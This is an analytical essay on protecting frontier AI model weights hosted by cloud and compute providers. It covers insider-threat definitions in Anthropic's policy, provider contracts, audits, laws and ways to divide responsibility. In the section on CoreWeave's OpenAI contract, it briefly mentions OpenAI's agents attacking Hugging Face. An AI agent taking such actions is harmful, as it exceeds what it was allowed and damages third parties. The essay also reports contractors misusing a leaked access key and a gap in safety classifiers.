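The policy did not specify how to treat someone who fits both an excluded category and an included one. A provider's engineer who steals weights on an executive's orders may be an insider, who is out of scope, but also belongs to a corporate espionage team, which is in scope. A criminal gang that takes over an administrator's account raises the same problem. If the exclusion always took precedence, the promise to stop criminals would not cover one of their usual methods, which is stealing a login from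 someone with access.

Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and to aim to clarify the wording in the next update. This makes it hard to show that Anthropic broke the promise, and it means that outsiders could not tell in advance how much the promise covered.

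### Could the theft succeed?

Habryka's first step holds whenever the provider can access a running model's decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that access, but under its 2025 plan Anthropic still relied on providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. This supports Habryka's view of the technology at the time.

The best counterargument is that someone who can walk up to a server can't necessarily read what is on it. AWS designs its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can log in and read customers' data, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps in the design. This is a strong defence against a lone administrator, but a weaker one against AWS itself, whose engineers could change the design if an executive approved.

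Such a change would probably need several specialists, any of whom might refuse or report it. Habryka may be right that the electronics would be no great obstacle, but he gives too little weight to how hard it would be to organise the theft and keep it secret. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a theft from a working AI cluster. Clinton has also said nothing about partnerships, so outsiders have only his word. Habryka acknowledged that publishing more detail could help attackers.

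A later case shows that a developer's safeguards do not always reach its partners. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates that the gap involved contractors' use of Claude.

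A few contractors at data-labelling companies had also exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors did not work for a compute provider. Still, the case shows that partners' staff sometimes misuse their access, and that a developer can be wrong about where its safeguards are working.

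### Would anyone try?

Habryka estimated a chance of about 50 percent that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about 6 percent that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky gave no figure but considered the whole scenario unlikely. Both men relied on personal judgement rather than records of past thefts.

Habryka also described a case where theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft pays if discovery would cost the company less than about 30 percent of its value.

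This calculation leaves out the executives' own risk of prison and the effect on the provider's other customers, who would have reason to fear for their own data. Google and Amazon would also endanger the minimum payments that Anthropic has promised them. A company that stole the weights would have trouble using them openly, although its researchers could study them in private. Habryka compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That case shows that managers at a large company sometimes take enormous legal risks, but not how often.

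No such attempt had become public by early December 2026, a year after Habryka's estimate. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even at 6 percent an attempt was unlikely, and a successful theft might never be discovered.

A single dishonest employee is a more common threat than a plot by executives. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing Google's AI trade secrets to benefit China. Ding stole from his own employer, but a technician at a compute provider could take a bribe to steal from a customer. Vetting, cameras and a rule that two people must approve access would work better against that technician than against an executive, who could order colleagues to alter the logs. A developer could reasonably promise protection against the technician but not against the provider's leadership, but it should state which threats its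 promise covers.

### What the policy has promised since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had written during the dispute that including so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake.

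Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) does not list attackers or define an insider, and it has no clause on third-party environments. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which included a 2025 requirement that partners have equivalent controls. That requirement presumably still applies, but readers have to find it in the older report.

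The basic protections also have a narrower purpose now. For models that could help people make known types of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic wants to keep individuals and fairly small teams from becoming much more dangerous, and it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". If a hyperscaler stole Claude to improve its own models, the protections would not clearly have failed at this purpose. The new policy is therefore close to the position Karnofsky took in November.

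Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. It suggests protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4, and controls on a developer's employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". It makes no similar recommendation about a compute provider's CEO. However, it says that companies under a credible shared safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". That reasoning suggests that a developer aiming for this level of security should count Amazon, Google and Microsoft as possible thieves until they join such a regime.

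Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments to future security, since SL4 is now only a recommendation. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. Such honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise that Anthropic could not keep, but also to state openly what the remaining promise leaves out.

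Habryka had suggested three ways to do that, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the excluded group, or a clear definition of "insider". Anthropic adopted none of them. It removed the disputed wording but did not say whether the protections it still promises cover a provider's technicians, executives or both.

Anthropic now describes its safeguards in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It must either keep to the practices described there or report noteworthy changes. Readers could eventually learn more from these reports than from the old list, but the February 2026 report covers weight security in only about two pages of an appendix. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

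### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta give critics less to test than Anthropic's policy does. The table compares all four. The last column is a judgement based on who employs the technicians.

| Policy | What it provides for weight security | Who runs most of the data centres | Are the technicians the developer's own insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
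| Anthropic, version 3.4 | At least the ASL-3 protections; SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Other companies | Disputed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A "High" security standard for highly capable models, described mainly by types of control | Other companies | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Recommended levels from about RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Google | Yes |
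| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Restricted access and protection against theft for models that Meta considers too risky to release | Meta | Yes, at its own sites |

OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic because it also depends heavily on rented machines. Its framework does not specify whether a provider's executive is an insider, an outside attacker or a supplier. Habryka's argument would not apply to OpenAI in quite the same form, because OpenAI did not publish a comparable list of attackers. Anthropic drew more criticism partly because it had been more specific, which gives other developers an unfortunate reason to stay vague.

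Google avoids most of the argument over who counts as an insider because it is both developer and provider. A technician who repairs a server running Gemini, Google's own model, is a Google employee and therefore an insider under any definition. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so if Google promises SL3 for a model, it has to protect that model from its own technicians. It can vet, monitor and discipline them without negotiating with another company.

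A Google technician repairing a server that runs Claude may have the same access as when repairing one that runs Google's own model. However, the technician works for Anthropic's supplier, which also sells a competing model. Anthropic can ask Google for equivalent controls, but it can't choose the technician or order an investigation.

Google's executives have no reason to steal a model Google already owns, so the corporate motive that worried Habryka does not apply to Gemini. A bribed employee could still steal Gemini, as one could steal Claude. Google loses some of its advantage when it sells Gemini for use in customers' own data centres, because it then has to trust another company's staff and buildings, as Anthropic does.

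## What do contracts, audits and laws require of each side?

A developer's published security policy does not bind its compute provider. Most of the developer's enforceable rights against the provider come from their contract, which outsiders can rarely read. For example, Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave did file its contracts with OpenAI and Meta, with some terms blacked out.

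### Two contracts with the same provider

Small customers normally accept standard terms. At AWS, Microsoft and Google, these terms broadly make the customer responsible for its accounts, settings and data, and the provider responsible for reasonable safeguards in its own systems. The providers promise to report breaches without undue delay, but don't commit to a fixed number of hours. They generally answer a request for an audit with an independent auditor's report, and usually limit their liability to about what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. CoreWeave's published terms for a service called ARENA make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, even by people who used them without permission.

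Larger customers can negotiate. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare-metal servers, dates from May 2025. By September 2025, OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). The table compares the main text of the two agreements.

| Question | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
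|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a stolen customer login? | Meta | OpenAI, except where CoreWeave or its subcontractor caused the problem by breaking the agreed security standards |
| How soon must the customer report an incident? | Promptly, or immediately if someone misuses its account | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours |
| How soon must CoreWeave report one? | Immediately, with a blacked-out time limit | Without undue delay, with a blacked-out time limit |
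| Can CoreWeave suspend service to protect its own network? | Yes, at its sole discretion | No |
| Which outsiders' claims does CoreWeave cover? | Claims about intellectual property or contractual rights | Many kinds, including claims over security incidents, in proportion to its fault |
| Is there a cap on liability for security failures? | Yes, amount blacked out | Yes, amount blacked out |

Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI is "solely responsible for securing the Customer Environment", meaning whatever it installs and runs on the servers, unless CoreWeave causes an incident there by breaching the security standards. CoreWeave must protect its own equipment and buildings at least as well as it protects its own data, and must keep up with recognised industry standards. It must get OpenAI's approval before subcontracting any core part of the service, and it is responsible for the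 subcontractor's mistakes as if they were its own. These subcontractor terms matter when a neocloud leases space, because the developer has no contract with the landlord.

Neither contract mentions model weights in its main text. In both, weights fall under a general term for the files a customer creates or stores. The security standards attached to each contract may contain more specific rules, but they are missing from the public filings.

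OpenAI can ask CoreWeave for stricter security than the standards require, but CoreWeave may treat the request as a new feature. CoreWeave must then offer the feature at cost plus a profit margin, on terms both companies accept, unless the request is impracticable. Providers have little reason to pay for a measure that only one tenant needs, and this arrangement largely solves that problem by charging the tenant. For example, a developer that wants electronic devices banned near its weights can pay for the ban. Smaller developers on standard terms don't have this right.

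#### Testing, warnings and evidence

OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to break in. It must give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found an open management network, it could therefore press CoreWeave to close it but could not freely warn other tenants. The contract's main text gives OpenAI no general right to inspect CoreWeave's buildings, although CoreWeave must answer reasonable requests for information about its standards.

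The Meta contract also bars CoreWeave from telling other companies or the press about a security incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires disclosure. Meta has good reasons for this, since a careless announcement could reveal its secrets or mislead its users. But another tenant exposed to the same flaw might not learn of it until CoreWeave and Meta agree on what to say.

CoreWeave must notify OpenAI if an unauthorised person has obtained OpenAI's confidential information or entered a subcontractor's facility associated with that information. It probably would not have to report an open network that nobody is known to have used. CoreWeave must monitor for suspicious activity, but the contract's main text does not clearly require it to report a near miss.

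After an incident, each company leads the investigation of its own systems. CoreWeave must preserve its records, cooperate with OpenAI's investigation and plan with OpenAI how to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI must also cooperate if CoreWeave asks, and CoreWeave pays OpenAI's costs of doing so unless OpenAI's security failure caused the incident. These clauses would be very useful after a theft of model weights, when each company may hold only part of the evidence.

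#### A tenant that the provider cannot cut off

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service for a legal order, a regulator's binding demand, an agreed outage, an event beyond its control or an unpaid bill. OpenAI can also request a suspension. The contract does not list a threat to CoreWeave's network or to another company as a ground for suspension. CoreWeave also cannot end the contract because OpenAI uses the service unlawfully, and its only remedy in that case is compensation.

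OpenAI had good reason to ask for this protection, because a mistaken suspension could be very costly. But the companies signed the contract more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If agents on CoreWeave's machines had launched a similar attack, CoreWeave could have warned OpenAI, but under the main text it could not have cut OpenAI off on its own judgement. A narrower clause could let CoreWeave briefly block outgoing traffic instead of suspending service.

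### How a liability cap compares with the loss

If a contract caps the provider's liability at twelve months of fees, a small developer that pays $2 million a year for computing could recover at most $2 million. If a thief stole a model that the developer had spent $50 million to train, that amount would cover 4 percent of the training cost and none of the lost business.

A very large customer would have a much higher cap. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. If a contract of that size used the twelve-month formula, the cap would be $15 billion.

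However, for a large developer the type of loss may matter more than the cap. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, losing 5 percent of a year's revenue to a theft would cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion. That is well below $15 billion, but cloud contracts commonly exclude lost revenue, so Anthropic might recover none of it.

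The OpenAI contract excludes lost revenue too, but not if CoreWeave has broken its duty of confidentiality or committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These exceptions also remove the cap, but a breach of the security standards alone is subject to a cap. So if an outsider stole OpenAI's weights because CoreWeave had misconfigured a network, CoreWeave's liability could depend on whether a court treated the incident as a security failure, a breach of confidentiality or both. The Meta contract settles this question in CoreWeave's favour by stating that a security failure is not a breach of confidentiality, but the main text of the OpenAI contract has no such sentence.

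It is similarly unclear whether the exception for wilful misconduct would apply if a CoreWeave technician stole the weights for a bribe, against the company's own rules. The exception would clearly apply if CoreWeave's leaders ordered the theft.

The OpenAI contract also lists costs that count as direct damages, so the exclusion does not apply to them. They include government fines, notices to individuals, and up to a year of credit monitoring or identity-theft insurance for people affected. These costs are typical of a leak of personal data, but a theft of weights might involve none of them and still erase the developer's lead over competitors.

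If both companies were at fault, CoreWeave has to cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI only in proportion to its share of the blame. For example, if injured customers won $100 million from OpenAI and a court attributed 60 percent of the fault to CoreWeave, CoreWeave would owe $60 million, subject to the cap, and OpenAI would bear the other $40 million. Hui and colleagues prefer this sort of arrangement to a fixed refund, but it works only if the evidence shows who was careless, and the contract has no formula for dividing the blame.

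A provider cannot pay more in damages than it has, whatever its contract says. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the risks of buying the company's shares. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), one of these risks is that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning concerns AI accidents and misuse generally, but a theft of weights could lead to such an incident if the thief used the model for an attack. Most of the victims would have no contract with either the provider or the developer.

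The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's models write a growing share of the company's code and could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. A contract like OpenAI's would make the developer responsible for such a flaw in its own environment, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### What an audit report proves

A developer that cannot inspect a data centre can ask for an auditor's report on it. CoSAI's list of what a platform provider should maintain includes SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, three common forms of assurance that cover different things.

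| Assurance | Who issues it | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Whether the company's controls met chosen criteria over a period, often 6 to 12 months | That the controls would stop a skilled attacker, or that they cover every site |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | That the company has a system for finding and managing security risks within a stated scope | That each server is set up securely |
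| FedRAMP | The US government, after an assessment that is usually independent | That a particular cloud service meets a set of federal security requirements | That the provider's other services meet them |

SOC 2 also has a Type I report, which covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report is more useful because the auditor checks whether the controls worked over time. If a company claims to remove departing employees' access within a day, the auditor might choose 25 departures and check the records for each one. The Type II report describes the tests and any exceptions, so a customer should read those details as well as the auditor's overall opinion.

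ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which risks matter and which controls to adopt, and must justify omitting any control on the standard's reference list. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. A certificate for a neocloud's head office may not cover all the data centres it rents, so the customer needs to check the certificate's scope.

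FedRAMP is for cloud services used by US federal agencies. Its levels of requirements depend on how much harm a breach could do, and the provider must keep reporting on its security after approval. Approval covers a defined service, so a provider's government cloud may be approved while a new cluster of AI chips is not. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers also have no formal way to certify compliance with US arms-export rules, which require companies to keep certain defence data from foreign persons. Many therefore choose an audit by an organisation accredited under FedRAMP.

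None of the three audits is designed around an attacker who wants to steal model weights. A provider could pass all three without testing whether one tenant can reach another's network card. The audits are still useful because they can find missing background checks, old accounts and unread alarms, but a clean report does not show that a system meets RAND's SL3 or SL4.

#### How a customer inherits controls

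Controls that a developer inherits from its provider can also count in the developer's own audit. For example, if a developer's customers want proof that guards protect the servers holding their data, the developer shows its auditor the provider's SOC 2 report, and the auditor accepts it instead of visiting the building. Otherwise, a provider with 500 customers would have to admit 500 auditors.

A developer can inherit a provider's security controls, but the provider's audit report lists things customers must do for those controls to work, such as removing former employees from the rental console. The developer's own report can exclude the provider's controls from the audit, which auditors call the carve-out method, and list what the developer assumes the provider does. Neither auditor's opinion then covers the whole system, so someone has to compare the two lists.

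Suppose a developer rents servers from a neocloud that leases space from a landlord. The developer's audit report excludes building security as the neocloud's responsibility, and the neocloud's report excludes the guards as the landlord's. Both reports are accurate and contain no exceptions. But if the landlord has no audit report, or its report covers a different building, no auditor has checked who can physically reach the servers.

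Gaps can also arise between controls that each company's auditor has tested. For example, the neocloud's auditor may confirm that the neocloud wipes drives when a customer closes its account, while the developer's auditor confirms that the developer encrypts its final weights. If a technician removes a failed drive during training, while it still holds an unencrypted checkpoint, neither control applies. The drive leaves the server with readable weights on it, even though both companies followed the procedures their auditors tested.

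Gaps can also arise when the two sides' audit reports cover different periods. A provider's report might cover January to June and the developer's the whole calendar year. For the second half, the developer would have only the provider's statement that nothing important had changed. Training clusters can grow quickly, so six months is long enough for a provider to add a building or a replacement network that the auditor never examined.

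A developer can reduce these gaps by following one checkpoint from creation to deletion and finding a tested control for every step. It should do this separately for each provider, because a control inherited from AWS does not apply at CoreWeave.

### What the law requires

Some laws impose security duties whether or not the contract mentions them. The table shows these laws and their start dates as of early 2026, so it does not reflect later amendments, court rulings or federal legislation. The last column lists what the law leaves unassigned.

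| Law | Developer | Compute provider | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | No duty under this provision just for renting out machines | Making the provider cooperate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, voluntary, published July 2025 | If it signs, set a security goal covering outsiders and insiders; report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | None, unless it also develops models and signs | Making the provider cooperate |
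| EU NIS2 directive, national laws due October 2024 | Usually none just for building a model | Manage security risks, including suppliers; warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours | Special protection for model weights |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | None | Reporting a theft of weights that injures nobody |
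| New York's RAISE Act, due to start January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | None | Securing the rented infrastructure |
| SEC incident rule, from December 2023 | If publicly traded, disclose a material incident within four business days of judging it material | The same | Incidents at private companies |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting law of 2022, awaiting a final rule | If covered, report a major incident within 72 hours | The same | All reporting under this law until the rule takes effect |

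The EU AI Act comes closest to making the developer responsible for security across the whole chain. Its cybersecurity duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Act makes no exception for rented infrastructure. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers under these rules, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

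Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign it must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The same question caused trouble for Anthropic. A
 developer's regulator may learn its answer before the public does.

NIS2 is the main EU law that applies directly to compute providers. It covers cloud and data-centre companies, generally those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must manage their security risks, and their executives must approve and oversee the measures. But NIS2 treats cloud companies as important because other businesses depend on their services, not because they may hold AI models worth stealing. A provider could meet the general standard without adopting the measures RAND recommends for protecting model weights.

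California's SB 53 requires developers to write a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which covers a compute provider's technicians whether they count as internal or external. The developer chooses the level of protection, but California can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework. This makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable, but also gives developers a reason to make them vague.

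New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could override one.

US trade-secret law gives developers another reason to protect their weights. A company can sue a thief under the federal statute only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. If a developer knowingly left readable weights with a careless provider, the thief could argue that the developer had not met this requirement.

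#### Who learns of a theft, and when

If an intruder copies a developer's checkpoint from a neocloud that is subject to NIS2, and the incident is significant, the neocloud must warn its national authority within 24 hours of discovering it, send a fuller notice within 72 hours of discovery, and normally submit a final report within a month of that notice. It must also inform affected customers without undue delay where appropriate, but NIS2 sets no deadline in hours for this.

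The developer's deadlines depend on when it learns of the theft. Under the EU code, it must report a serious breach within five days of becoming aware of it. If the neocloud tells it on Friday, the report is due on Wednesday, nine days after the discovery. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, could therefore receive the developer's report more than a week after another European authority learned of the theft.

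A developer whose model weights are stolen may not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft might qualify later if someone used the model to hurt people, but by then the state would have lost the chance to prepare. If the theft is likely to matter to investors, a publicly traded developer may have to disclose it to them before it has to tell California. The SEC's rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so it still applies if the developer rents its servers.

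A contract can close part of this gap by setting a short deadline for the provider to warn the developer, preferably no longer than the provider's deadline for warning the authorities. The OpenAI contract sets such a deadline, but CoreWeave blacked out its length.

#### Abandoned US rules

The US government has twice proposed a larger role for compute providers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could assist cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues compared this to the checks banks make on their customers, and proposed extending it to domestic customers with very large workloads. Part of the department's proposal rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not completed the rule by early 2026. Under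 the rule, the government would have learned who was renting the chips, but stronger protection for the customers' work would not have been required.

A chip-export rule issued in January 2025 came closer to that. It would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and required some companies building data centres abroad to meet security standards in return for easier access to chips. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

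### Four ways to assign responsibility

Suppose a neocloud leaves a default network key active, and another tenant uses it to reach a storage server and copies an old checkpoint that the developer left there unencrypted. Either company could have prevented the theft. There are at least four ways to decide who should be held responsible.

#### The developer answers for everything

The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach. It gives the regulator one company to question, the one that chose the provider, knows what the weights are worth and decided where to put them. Similarly, under EU financial regulation, a bank that outsources its computing remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. In the example, the developer would answer to the regulator for the network key as well as the checkpoint, and could then try to recover its losses from the neocloud.

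The developer cannot inspect the provider's management network or dismiss its technicians, and when chips are scarce, it may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers. Holding the developer responsible for things it cannot control might add paperwork but do little to improve security.

But a developer can refuse to put its best model with a weak provider, encrypt its checkpoints and pay for stricter controls. OpenAI's contract shows that a large customer can obtain testing rights, evidence and better security. This argument applies much less to a small developer on standard terms. EU financial regulation partly addresses this problem for banks by requiring certain terms in their computing contracts and supervising the most important technology suppliers directly. A law that relied on AI developers could do the same.

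#### The provider has its own legal duties

Heim and colleagues argue that governments could require security measures from providers that host frontier AI, as they already do from data centres that handle health records or defence data. Providers' commercial incentives may be too weak, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model also benefits people who have no contract with the provider or the developer. One provider also serves several developers, so a regulator can improve security for all of them by supervising a single company. The government could enforce the requirements by making providers register, much as a bank needs a charter before it can accept insured deposits. In the example, the neocloud would face a penalty for the network key regardless of what the developer had done with its checkpoint.

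Small providers would find such duties hardest to afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a provider with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 10 percent for a neocloud with $200 million. Some neoclouds would leave the market, and developers would depend even more on the hyperscalers, several of which compete with them in AI.

Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to providers capable of supporting AI work on a very large scale, and expect this to keep the effect on competition small. This would exempt a neocloud that rents a few hundred chips to university researchers. However, a size limit does not fully answer the concern, because a small provider that serves a leading model may hold a complete copy of its weights. It would be better to base the duties on what a provider holds, regardless of its size. A neocloud could then avoid the strictest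 duties by declining to host leading models, or meet those duties and charge the developer for doing so.

Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move their work to countries with weaker rules, and therefore want other governments to adopt the same scheme. Until they do, a country could at least apply its rules to any provider that serves a covered model to its residents.

#### One accountable party for each task

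CoSAI's rule would make the neocloud accountable for the network key and the developer accountable for encrypting the checkpoint. Contracts already use this approach to some extent. For example, CoreWeave and OpenAI each lead the investigation of their own systems. CoSAI argues that a company will fail to demonstrate compliance if it cannot match each control to an owner, and that separate contracts with several suppliers create blind spots where work passes from one supplier to another. A list of owners is also cheap to produce, so this is the easiest approach for a small provider.

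The theft required two failures, and a list of separate tasks may leave nobody accountable for the weights as a whole. If the list omitted old checkpoints, the company that should have deleted them might not be accountable at all.

The companies can add the missing task to the list by making the developer accountable for the complete path of the weights and requiring the provider to give the developer the information it needs. The law can spare people harmed by the theft the argument over fault. Under EU data-protection law, if a company and its data processor are both responsible for the same harm involving personal data, the victim can claim full compensation from either one, and the two then divide the cost. A similar rule for stolen weights would protect the public better than a task list, but a small provider might need insurance it could not buy.

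#### Joint certification

Under this approach, an assessor would test one developer's model on one provider's infrastructure and certify the combination. In the example, the assessor might enter as another tenant, find the storage server and discover the readable checkpoint. If each company had a separate auditor, both could easily miss it, because the file belongs to the developer, outside the neocloud auditor's scope, and the network belongs to the neocloud, outside the developer auditor's scope. US federal agencies have a partial precedent in that a senior official must accept the risk of operating a system before an agency uses it, including the risk from controls inherited from a cloud provider.

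Joint certification could be expensive and slow, since each pair of developer and provider would need its own assessment. A developer with five providers would need at least five assessments, and a provider with 20 developers would need at least 20. A change to the serving software or the network could make a certificate out of date. Developers would also hesitate to reveal their defences to a provider that sells a competing model.

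Most of this work could be shared. The assessor could accept the provider's existing audits of guards and staff vetting, and test only the two companies' joint arrangements, such as those for key handovers, failed drives, shared networks and emergency contacts. Only important changes to these arrangements would require a new test. The assessor could see both companies' secrets without revealing either's to the other.

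For a small neocloud, the cost of an assessment would depend on who pays and how often the neocloud can reuse the result. If the developer pays for the first assessment and the neocloud keeps the tested design for its next customer, the second assessment should cost much less. If every developer insists on a different design, the neocloud would have to repeat most of the work each time, and the hyperscalers would again have the advantage.
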